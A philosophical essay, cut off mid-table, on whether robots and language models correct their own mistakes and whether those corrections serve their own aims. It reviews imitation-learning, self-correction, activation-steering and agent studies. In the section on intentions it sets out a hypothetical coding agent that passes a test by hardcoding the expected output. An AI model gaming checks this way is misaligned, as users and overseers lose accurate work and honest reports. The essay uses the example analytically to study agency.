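Both limits count an action as an error if it differs from the expert's. This works for a choice between a few options, but a robot's steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions can vary continuously, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A 1 mm deviation growing by 10 percent a step, for example, would reach nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. This can happen even when disturbances would die away on their own if the robot did nothing. Errors can grow this way because a correction that stabilises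 one system may destabilise another, and the demonstrations may not show which of the two the robot is in.

In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, sending no commands at all eventually worked better than any of the policies they trained. The policies improved when they carried out four or eight actions at a time without checking the results, which is called action chunking. Less feedback can help because feedback is only useful if the corrections are about right. For example, a driver who corrects by two and a half times her deviation would do better to steer less.

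Simchowitz and colleagues found that more varied demonstrations can also prevent the problem, presumably because they include more ways of being slightly off course. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both remedies. But when small disturbances grow by themselves, as they do when someone balances a broom on one hand, there are cases that no method can handle from recorded demonstrations alone.

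### Practising on mistakes

In a common variant of DAgger, a human operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. *Recova* (2026) reports that training on data collected this way raised a robot's average success from 23.8 to 77.5 percent on tasks such as stacking rings and packing a pencil box. Adding separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5 percent. These skills helped most with the rings and pencils, where one misplaced item blocks everything that follows. On another task, drawing a mahjong tile, the operator took over in seven of eight attempts in the first round of training and none of seven in the fourth.

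Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for success, doesn't need anyone to demonstrate the correction. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined it with human corrections in *π\*0.6*. They trained a second network to predict how many steps remained until the robot succeeded. If the predicted number rose after an action, the action was probably a mistake. They then trained the policy on both good and bad actions, labelled as such, and prompted it for good ones at run time. They always labelled human corrections as good.

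The final policy completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as a version that had not yet practised on the robot, and it failed about half as often. Amin and colleagues warn that human corrections are unlikely to fix everything, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts can't reliably improve details such as speed. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position from which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 practice runs, with rewards but no human corrections, it succeeded 97 percent of the time.

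These figures don't measure how well the robots guide their actions. A robot may fail less often because it recovers from mistakes or because it makes fewer of them. The T-shirt result may well come from making fewer mistakes, and a robot that folds perfectly when left alone could still be unable to recover if somebody tugged a sleeve.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a later Physical Intelligence model, learned from failed attempts as well as successful ones. The researchers labelled training runs with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot was making a mistake. At run time, they prompted the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. This single model roughly matched the separate policies that Amin and colleagues had trained for espresso, box and laundry tasks. It did worse when trained without the runs that earlier policies had produced.

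Engineers can also create mistakes on purpose, by disturbing the robot during practice or by adding a disturbance and its correction to a recording of a successful attempt. *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says the drawback of training on failures is that each new type may require more data and training.

### Interfering with robots in mid-task

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, tested robots on disturbances absent from their training. For each task, the policy first copied about 115 demonstrations on average, then improved through about 1,000 practice runs with reinforcement learning. During the tests, people pulled on a towel that one robot was folding, twisted against another robot for up to four seconds as it unscrewed a nut, and dragged, pushed and tapped a cardboard box during folding. The robots succeeded in 90 percent of the towel trials and in every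 trial of the other disturbed tasks, for an average of 96 percent.

This does not establish that reinforcement learning was responsible, because Lei and colleagues did not report the same tests for policies that had only copied people. Without interference, two such policies succeeded 45 and 68 percent of the time on average, while the final policies always succeeded. The copying policies would probably have done worse than the final policies under interference too, though we can't say by how much. The disturbances may also have been less new to the final policies than they seem. During practice, these policies sometimes failed and tried slightly random variations, so they had probably encountered towels in awkward positions, even if nobody had pulled one.

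Zhang and colleagues tested models trained almost entirely on successful demonstrations. One was π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. In simulation, it succeeded 98 percent of the time when left alone but only 36 percent of the time when the instruction changed partway through. The researchers also physically disturbed it during longer simulated tasks, with and without a recovery system they had designed. The table shows how often it then succeeded.

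| Disturbance | Model alone | With recovery system |
|---|---|---|
| Arm collision | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| Failed grasp | 65.0% | 90.2% |
| Displaced object | 43.8% | 87.5% |
| Tipped object | 28.0% | 86.3% |

Copying alone evidently gave the model some ability to recover, especially from a failed grasp. A gripper that has closed on nothing is still close to where it was before the grasp, so the model can often succeed by continuing to copy the demonstrations.

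The recovery system leaves the model unchanged. It monitors the model's activations and intervenes when they differ too much from those in successful runs. It then finds a recent moment when things were still normal, simulates what the model would have done from there, and moves the arm, and any objects that matter, into positions from which the model can carry on. On a real arm, this raised success after interruptions from 21 to 90 trials in 100. The simulated average of 88 percent is slightly too high, and falls to 82 percent once Zhang and colleagues account for how often the arm could actually put objects back.

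Success rates are only indirect evidence of correction, but *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) measures the corrections themselves. After a disturbance, the torso's policy saved 35 grasps that would otherwise have failed because the object slipped or tipped over. On average, it made larger corrections in those cases than when the grasp would have succeeded anyway. However, its corrections against slipping often tipped the object over, and some boxes apparently could no longer be saved by the time it could respond.

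### Which corrections amount to a guidance disposition

If for now we treat a robot's task as its aim, we can ask whether feedback that engineers built in, correction learned in training, and recovery from unfamiliar disturbances each count as a guidance disposition.

Feedback that engineers build in may have a different target from the task. Beneath the π0.7 model, for example, is a simple controller that moves each joint towards the angle the model has commanded. Controllers of this type typically apply a force of

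a × (commanded angle − actual angle) − b × (speed of the joint)

where a and b are numbers that engineers choose. If somebody nudges the arm, the controller pushes back. But if somebody moves the cup the arm is reaching for, the controller takes the arm to where the cup used to be. It is disposed to correct joint angles, and this is not a disposition to guide the making of coffee.

Only the model can respond to the cup's new position. It plans 50 steps at a time and carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new plan. Most of the robots take 50 steps a second, so they follow each plan for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The robot can therefore guide its actions while it makes an espresso, which takes minutes, but it can't guide a movement that ends within a third of a second. People, by comparison, begin to correct a reach about 0.1 seconds after the target jumps.

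Other built-in feedback does track the task. Zhang and colleagues' recovery system detects when a run is going wrong and corrects it, so the robot as a whole has a guidance disposition even though the learned model has only a patchy one. This seems no stranger than a person relying on different parts of the brain to adjust a movement and to stop it.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that divides the work between two learned models. One breaks a task into steps and checks whether each has succeeded before starting the next. The other writes short descriptions of what to do, which can include ways to recover from a failure, and then controls the movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that the successor system can correct itself when a step fails. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics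 ER 2* adds that it now looks for failures in live video instead of still images, so it can catch them as they happen. Engineers designed these systems to check and retry, but the models learned to recognise failures through training.

The successor can also stop the robot safely if a person comes too close. Stopping is part of guidance, but this stop may be unrelated to how the task is going. A robot could be carrying a watering can without any trouble when someone walks up to it. The stop belongs to a guidance disposition only if the robot's aim includes keeping people safe as well as delivering the can.

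Learned correction amounts to a guidance disposition if it covers a reasonable range of errors and brings the robot back towards its goal. A policy that had learned only one movement for one misplaced ring would be more like Ryle's child who has memorised the answers to multiplication problems. Recovery from unfamiliar disturbances is good evidence that a policy has learned something more general, because nobody could have trained a separate response to each one. The case for a learned guidance disposition is therefore strongest for the robots that Lei and colleagues tested, at least with towels, nuts and boxes.

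The disposition comes in degrees, as control does on Shepherd's definition, and its strength depends on which disturbances we count. π0.5 recovers from about two in three failed grasps, but from little more than one in four cases where an object tips over.

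## How language models correct their own work

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running it picks one and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, so everything it writes becomes part of its input. If it writes that 17 × 6 is 104, that error can affect the tokens that follow.

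This loop makes correction possible but awkward, because a model can't normally delete a token the way a robot can take a ring off the wrong peg. It can only add a correction afterward, such as "Wait, that should be 102." Many recent models, known as reasoning or thinking models, first work through a problem at length, so they can make and correct mistakes before giving a final answer.

The loop shows the model what it has written, but not whether that is correct. A driver can see that her car has drifted, but nothing in the text marks 104 as wrong. The model has to detect the mistake with much the same competence that produced it. It may still succeed, because checking can be easier than calculating. Since 7 × 6 is 42, the product has to end in 2, so 104 can't be right.

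A model may correct itself partway through an answer. It may also revise a finished answer at a user's request, using the old answer and the request as input. Or it may work as an agent, acting through tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code and receiving the results as further input. A failed test, for example, gives the model new information about the problem, which a bare request to check again does not.

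### What correction is worth

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose the model catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error, and the chance of success is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round to ask how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to s. If p is the chance of getting each step right, the answer is about

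ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For even odds of success, that is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. Catching nine in ten mistakes therefore allows the model to do tasks ten times as long.

Checking can also do harm. If the same model wrongly "corrects" one in 100 of its right steps, about 1.1 percent of steps end up wrong, and its chance of finishing the task falls to 33 percent, slightly lower than with no checks. A disposition to correct is therefore useful only if it leaves most correct work alone.

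### Asking a model to check its answer

Early models often failed in this way. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using the review. The table shows how often two of the models were right. For the last column, the researchers used the correct answers to stop each model as soon as it got the question right.

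| Questions | Model | First answer | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| School mathematics | GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| Common sense | GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| Common sense | GPT-4 | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

GPT-4 attempted 200 of the mathematics problems and got 191 right the first time, so reviewing its work could correct at most nine answers but risked introducing errors into the other 191. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer in mathematics, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

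The last column suggests that the models could often find a better answer once an outside source had determined whether the first was wrong. But some of that improvement may come from guessing. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, so ruling out one option makes the next guess more likely to be right.

Improvement from extra attempts can also be mistaken for correction. Other researchers had improved results by having several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Huang and colleagues found that two rounds of this, using nine responses in all, got 83.0 percent of the mathematics problems right, while taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2 percent. A better later answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model found a mistake in an earlier one.

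### The same mistake in the user's message

A model that fails to correct a mistake may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by inserting the same error into either a user's message or the model's own answer. One model pointed out the mistake when a user's message claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own answer began with that claim, it ended the answer without correcting it.

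Tsui tested 14 models that were not reasoning models on simple questions, school mathematics and harder mathematical solutions. To compare the two conditions, he defined a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's, but in only 28 when the same error is in its own answer, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65 percent. The average across all the models was 64.5 percent. The models evidently had knowledge that they often failed to use on their own work.

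Models may still be unable to fix most of the mistakes they actually make. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The planted errors helped separate the two explanations, but they were probably easier to catch.

It is also unclear whether the error's author matters. A model responds to a user's message in a new turn but has to continue from an error in its own answer, and starting a new turn may make correction easier. Tsui's design can't separate these two explanations, so he attributes the difference to the text's role in the conversation rather than to its author.

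Inside two of the models, he found a pattern of activations corresponding to this role. He calculated the average difference between activations when the error was the model's and when it was the user's, then subtracted that difference at the end of the model's own errors. The models usually corrected more of their errors as a result. He derived the pattern from the school mathematics problems, but subtracting it also worked on the other tests, so it wasn't tied to one kind of mistake.

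A simpler intervention, adding the word "Wait" after the error, also reduced the blind spot, by 89.3 percent on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57 to 90 percent, close to the 91 percent of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it. "Wait" barely changed the activation pattern for conversational role, so there seems to be more than one way to trigger a correction.

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train models after they have learned to predict text. People prefer polished answers, and the typical example in the datasets he examined for ordinary models contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". Models trained on such answers, like robots trained to copy experts, get few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Training one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Over 98 percent of those examples were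 not about mathematics, although most of the tests were, so the model had apparently learned something more general than fixing particular sums.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The 100-step calculation assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of getting the next step right. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that needs almost no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words paired with numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

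Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model that stayed 99 percent accurate at every step would have made no mistakes in 86 percent of its runs, so the models were getting less accurate as they went along.

To find out whether the models got worse just because the text was getting longer, the researchers rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The models did worse when the record contained more mistakes. Even models with over 200 billion parameters were affected, though they were nearly perfect when the record was correct.

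A likely explanation is that developers first train language models to continue a text in the most probable way, and a page of wrong sums probably continues with more wrong sums. This tendency is the reverse of a guidance disposition, because one departure from the aim makes another more likely.

Reinforcement learning can teach a language model to correct its own mistakes, because it rewards right answers rather than plausible continuations of the text. Suppose a model attempts a problem many times. In some attempts it makes a mistake and carries on to a wrong answer. In others it makes the same mistake, writes "Wait", goes back and gets the answer right. If only right answers earn a reward, training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely, including those where the model backtracks.

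The results for reasoning models fit this account. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, so some recovered from their own errors slightly more often than from a user's. But models can also learn to backtrack by copying. DeepSeek trained two smaller models on 600,000 examples of reasoning, and their blind spots were on average 84 percent smaller than those of the models they came from. Reinforcement learning may matter mainly because it produces corrections that other models can copy.

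Sinha and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3 that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before answering. The models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. But the models may have worked out the answer afresh without finding the earlier mistakes. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and deleting the earlier turns also helped models that didn't think first.

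A long run of success, like the robots' success rates, could reflect few mistakes or many repairs. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn and get the total right at least 80 percent of the time. That allows about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, but the model may have made and corrected others.

### Disturbing a model in mid-answer

A planted error disturbs a model once, after which the model can correct it and carry on. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a continuous disturbance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain how to do something, such as calculate a probability. While the model wrote, they added a pattern for an unrelated topic to its activations at every token. This technique is called activation steering, although here it pushes the model off course.

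In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while pushing it towards the topic of body positions. It first described standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B openly started again in 7.4 percent of 4,877 disturbed answers. Its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8 percent of the 4,877. The four smaller models recovered in this way less than 1 percent of the time. These figures exclude answers that returned to the topic without an announcement.

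The improvement after a restart is weaker evidence of correction than it may seem. About half of Llama-3.3-70B's restarts led to a better score, but the last attempt would beat the first about half the time even if every attempt were independent. Stronger evidence is that no model restarted in any of the 7,892 answers written without the disturbance, so restarting was not just something these models did from time to time.

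To find out what set off the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of disturbed answers to the same model with the disturbance switched off. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the disturbed model, and about 95 percent of its restarts succeeded. So the model can detect that an answer has gone off topic from the text alone, without any signal that something has interfered with its activations. In this respect it resembles Ian Waterman, who can't feel his limbs and has to watch them to control them.

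Staying on topic afterwards is a separate achievement, because the disturbance continues. The researchers compared three kinds of text that Llama-3.3-70B wrote while they were still disturbing it, using a different scoring method from before:

- With nothing already written, its text scored 8.7 for relevance.
- When it continued from an ordinary passage on the right topic, its text scored 30.4.
- The text it had actually written after correcting itself scored 54.5.

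Having a relevant passage to continue from therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from something inside the model that resists the disturbance, or from the correction being especially helpful text to continue from. The corrected texts also apparently came from cases in which the restart had worked, so this selection may explain part of their high scores.

Some evidence suggests that particular internal features contribute to self-correction. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features of the activations that distinguished answers on the right topic from answers to a different question. Switching these off reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, while switching off random features did not reduce successful recoveries. However, the 26 features were mixed, and most restarts still happened without them.

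### Agents that can test their work

An agent has access to more than its own text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the software that calls the model, runs its tools and feeds back the results. Suppose an agent writes a program to sort names. The harness runs the program on a test list, the program crashes, and the error message becomes part of the model's input. The model can then respond to the error as well as to the code it wrote.

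OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives the most recent figures on how well this works. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports *Research acceleration*'s estimates of how often agents completed OpenAI's research tasks without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
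| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success also depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

If a task twice as long were just two shorter tasks in a row, the success rate would fall from 46 percent to 0.46², or 21 percent, but it fell only to 35 percent. Agents repairing their mistakes could produce this pattern, but so could researchers choosing carefully which long tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the comparison over time. The figures measure how often agents finished tasks, not how often they recovered from mistakes.

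Models also still get some help from people. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, an earlier OpenAI report found that, over the previous six months, more than half of successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range needed at least one human intervention. Some presumably corrected mistakes, though others may only have clarified what the researcher wanted.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, found that the length of tasks agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. This trend is also hard to interpret, because in the simple model, halving the rate of lasting errors roughly doubles the length of task an agent can do, whether it makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them.

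The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions a case in which Anthropic's model Claude diagnosed a broken data or software pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Claude tracked the results, adjusted, and stopped when the decision was someone else's. But the fault may not have been Claude's own, and Tsui's experiments suggest that this could matter.

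According to the same article, OpenAI withdrew three AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October, the day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it. It revised 14 more that day. A missed mistake does more damage with each later step that builds on it, so it helps to run tests during a task and not only at the end.

### Habit, disposition or software

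A model might write "Wait, that's not right" only because it has learned that such phrases often appear in good answers. McKenzie and colleagues produced something close to this by training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on invented examples in which an answer starts off topic and then corrects itself. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often under disturbance, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

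Tsui's fine-tuned model was also Llama-3.1-8B, yet its accuracy improved. One difference is that his errors ended once the model had written them, while McKenzie and colleagues kept disturbing their model. He also trained on real examples of reasoning instead of corrections written specifically for training. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that a continuing disturbance may limit how good any correction can be, and that training under disturbance might work better. Their result still shows that counting correction phrases is a poor way to measure correction.

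Writing "Wait" can still change what a model does next, because whatever the model writes becomes input. Cath, the cricketer who reminded himself to bowl from the back of the hand, used words in a similar way. A habit of writing "Wait" can be part of a disposition to correct if the model writes it mostly after mistakes and then does better. In Tsui's main experiment with the word, however, he added it himself to answers that all contained an error, so the models were repairing errors he had already detected.

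By these standards, Llama-3.3-70B has at most a weak disposition to get back on topic. Even with the disturbance switched off, it openly corrected no more than about one in seven of the answers that had gone off topic, though it usually succeeded when it tried. Telling it to watch for going off topic raised its restarts under disturbance from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, with about the same success rate, so it could have corrected itself much more often than it did. The case for a disposition to self-correct is stronger for reasoning models, at least in mathematics, because they recover from errors planted in their own work about as well as from errors in a user's message.

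An agent's corrections may come from the harness rather than the model. Suppose a model solves a task one time in five, and the harness discards each failure and starts again with no record of it. If a test reliably identifies success, ten attempts will produce a solution 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), even though the model has corrected nothing. To show that the model corrects its own work, we would need to find that it succeeds more often after seeing its failed attempt than when it starts fresh.

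A correction can still be the agent's own when the feedback comes from outside. A cook who turns down the heat when a thermometer reads too high is still guiding the cooking. Similarly, when a coding agent runs a test and rewrites the line that failed, the harness helps with the tracking and the model makes the adjustment. We can then credit the disposition to the agent as a whole, as we did for the robot whose separate recovery system returned it to familiar positions. This leaves open whether the model has an intention that these corrections serve.

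Some of the surrounding software does more than run tests. In *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* (2026), OpenAI describes a system that starts an agent when something changes and puts the agent's diagnosis through an adversarial review. If the reviewer is another model, the first model's mistakes are in its input rather than its own output, which Tsui suggests avoids the blind spot. Without the alerts and the review, the first model might repair faults just as well, but it would be told about fewer of them.

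## Whether a learned system's corrections serve its own intention

Suppose a coding agent is writing a program that sorts names. When its test fails, it rewrites a line and runs the test again, until the test passes. We can't tell from the result what its corrections were aimed at. If the test expects "Adams, Baker, Clark", a program that always prints those three names will pass. An agent that was trying to sort names and an agent that was only trying to pass the test could both stop at the same point.

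A person's corrections serve an intention only if the person's aim explains the direction the corrections tend to take, and a different aim could redirect them. To apply this test to a learned system, we have to find out whether it has an aim and whether that aim is its own.

### Whose aim it is

The coding agent's developers had an objective, which they tried to build into the training rewards. The user gave the agent an instruction. The agent may also have an internal state that directs what it does now. Suppose the developers rewarded passing tests because it is a convenient sign of a good program. If the agent prints the three names and stops, it has done neither what the developers hoped for nor what the user asked for, but it may have done exactly what it was aiming to do.

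The developers' objective can't itself guide a system's corrections, because training has usually finished by the time the system makes them. Similarly, natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but a child eating cake is not aiming at survival. The user's instruction is still in the system's input, but it guides a correction only if the system adopts it.

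Once the system does take it up, the instruction can become the system's own aim. A cook who receives an order for paella did not choose the dish, yet she aims to make it and turns down the heat if the rice starts to burn. What matters is which state directs the behaviour now, not who put it there. We can look for a state that does four things:

- It lasts while the system works towards the goal.
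- It selects means, so that the system pursues the same goal differently in different circumstances.
- It sets the standard for error, so that the system corrects departures from this goal and not from some other.
- If somebody alters it, the system's behaviour changes to match.

A thermostat's setting does most of this. It lasts, it determines which temperatures count as errors, and changing it changes what the thermostat does. But a thermostat has only one way to deal with a cold room, so its setting does not select among different means.

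A car's route planner does all four. It stores a destination, such as a hospital, chooses roads, finds a new route when the driver misses a turn, and directs her elsewhere if she enters another address. Few people would say that it intends to get to the hospital. If the hospital cancels her appointment, the driver turns back because she no longer has a reason to go, but the planner keeps giving directions. So a state can do all four and still be an aim only in a thin sense. An intention like the driver's also depends on her other aims and beliefs.

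### Goals written in a file

Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt how they act. That definition includes correction but does not specify whose aim the correction serves. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further and argue that some agents built on language models have beliefs, desires and plans.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a language model with a written backstory and a file of memories. The model rates each memory's importance, draws general conclusions from the memories, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This resident met all the others, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used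 their answers in its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini show that several theories of belief and desire count this agent as having both. According to Robert Stalnaker, a person who desires something is disposed to do what would achieve it if their beliefs were true. The party planner seems to be disposed in this way. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held that a creature has beliefs and desires if we can make good sense of its behaviour by ascribing them. It would be hard to explain why the agent had all those conversations without ascribing to it the goal of a party.

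Eric Schwitzgebel's theory is less favourable, because it holds that believing something also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences. An agent without consciousness would then be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories don't tie belief or desire to consciousness. They think we can conceive of someone who wants to do her duty but takes no pleasure in it, and that we could know visiting aliens had beliefs before knowing whether they were conscious.

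The sentence about the party persists because it is stored in a file, and it shapes the agent's choice of means. Deleting it would presumably stop the invitations. It is less clear that the sentence sets the standard for what counts as an error, because the underlying model first learned to continue texts plausibly and may be writing the part of someone who plans a party.

An actor who plays a burglar searches the drawers as if he wanted the jewels. If he finds them too early in the scene, he pretends not to have seen them, because he is trying to follow the play. We could test the party planner similarly by putting it in a story in which the party would most plausibly fail. Its corrections would be serving the goal in the file if it still tried to rescue the party, but not if it let the party fail because that made a better story.

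### Explaining behaviour by its aim

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and has causal control over what it does. An intentional agent, for List, acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. He tests whether a system is one by asking whether we need to describe it this way to explain its behaviour well. He thinks this need is evidence of agency but doesn't constitute it, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

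His condition of causal control is close to the requirement that altering an aim should alter behaviour. A mental state controls an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. For example, a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. She would not have raised it without that intention, and she would still have raised it if she had been sitting in another chair. Describing the exact state of her neurons would explain her action less well, because many slightly different states would have had the same result.

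One objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", whose outputs merely fit statistical patterns in text. List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that an accurate internal picture of the world could be very useful for predicting text, so training might produce one even though nobody set out to produce it. Whether a model has such states is then largely a matter for experiment, which seems right. List also argues that we have a reason to build AI systems with stable goals because we want to understand them, but this is not evidence that existing systems have such goals.

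Explanations in terms of aims can also be too easy to find. "It was trying to sort names" and "it was trying to pass the test" explain the coding agent's behaviour equally well, as long as the test is correct. We could tell them apart by putting a mistake in the test, so that it requires the output "Baker, Adams, Clark". An agent trying to sort names should object to the test or ignore it, while one trying to pass will change the program to print the names in the wrong order.

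Accounts based on reinforcement learning start from how a system acquires its standards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that on theories like Stalnaker's, even a simple system trained by rewards could have beliefs, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. They cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argued in 2023 that such systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He thinks those that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead may even act for reasons.

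This approach is promising because many of these systems learn to estimate how well things are going, and such an estimate could set a standard for error. But the estimate has to set that standard while the system acts. Amin and colleagues trained robots to make espresso with the help of a network that made such estimates, but the network only labelled actions for training, and the policy did not use it when running the robots. The network helps explain why the robots correct themselves, but it isn't an aim they have while making coffee.

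### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think this search is misguided. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status that people give to one another and sometimes to things, rather than a property that a model has or could have more of. This status varies with the observer and the setting. In Samoan, for example, a speaker's grammar can give clues to whom the speaker regards as an agent. In one study they cite, some people who had talked to a chatbot described it as agent-like and others did not.

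Timaite and Castelle also think talk of "increasingly agentic" models is convenient for the companies that make them. If a model is an agent, people may blame it, rather than the company or its developers, for the harm it causes. They recommend asking when people start to treat AI systems as agents, and who should be accountable when they do.

The warning about blame is a good one, but a system can have an aim without taking over its maker's responsibility. If a dog learns to steal sausages, the dog wants the sausages, but its owner is responsible for paying for them. Not everything about agency depends on the observer, either. People may disagree about whether to call the party planner an agent, but what they call it doesn't affect whether it stops sending invitations when somebody deletes its goal. The view that agency depends on the observer is more plausible for the route planner. Once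 we know everything it does with the destination, there may be nothing left to discover about whether the destination is really "its" aim.

### An agent that walks into walls

An aim can direct behaviour only if the system acts on what it represents. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested whether a language model does. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, move through a nine-by-nine grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 moves.

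To estimate what the model believed, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read its position and whether it had the key from its activations. To estimate what it valued, they worked backwards from its choices. They then defined the belief–action gap as

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

where both expectations use the model's estimated beliefs. Suppose the probes give an 80 percent chance that the model takes itself to be in square A, and a 20 percent chance that it takes itself to be in B. Moving up is worth 5 from A and 0 from B, so its expected value is 4. Moving right is worth 1 from A and 6 from B, so its expected value is 2. If the model moves right, the gap is 2.

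When the model had to move without reasoning first, the average gap was 0.467. After reasoning, it was 0.268. Yet the beliefs that the probes could read became vaguer, with the probes identifying the exact square 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent afterwards. So the model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs better after reasoning, but not because it had a more precise idea of where it was.

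These figures are rough. The estimated values predicted only 29.2 percent of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2 percent of those made after it, while guessing among four moves would predict 25 percent. Okcu and colleagues also estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so a gap of 0.1 may not mean quite the same thing in each.

The researchers' clearest examples are three moves in which the model walked into a wall. When they asked it about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. This is the reverse of Billy, the cyclist who steers correctly but misdescribes how he does it. However, the question and the move came from separate runs of the model, so it may have worked out that the way was blocked only because it was asked.

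The researchers tracked how each decision formed by cutting off the written reasoning at many points and making the model choose. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before it settled on one, which typically happened about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the written reasoning also included a stated choice. The preference had nearly always settled before that statement, usually hundreds of tokens earlier.

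The model's changes of mind rarely came with a change in what it reported about its surroundings. The researchers asked it six questions, about the walls on each side, the key and the door. At least one answer went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of 682 changes of mind. The changes could still have had a basis, because a player who realises that she needs the key before the door will change direction without changing her mind about where the walls are.

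The researchers then tried to change the model's preferred move, either by adding a sentence in favour of its second choice or by editing its activations.

| What the researchers changed | How often the model switched to the intended move |
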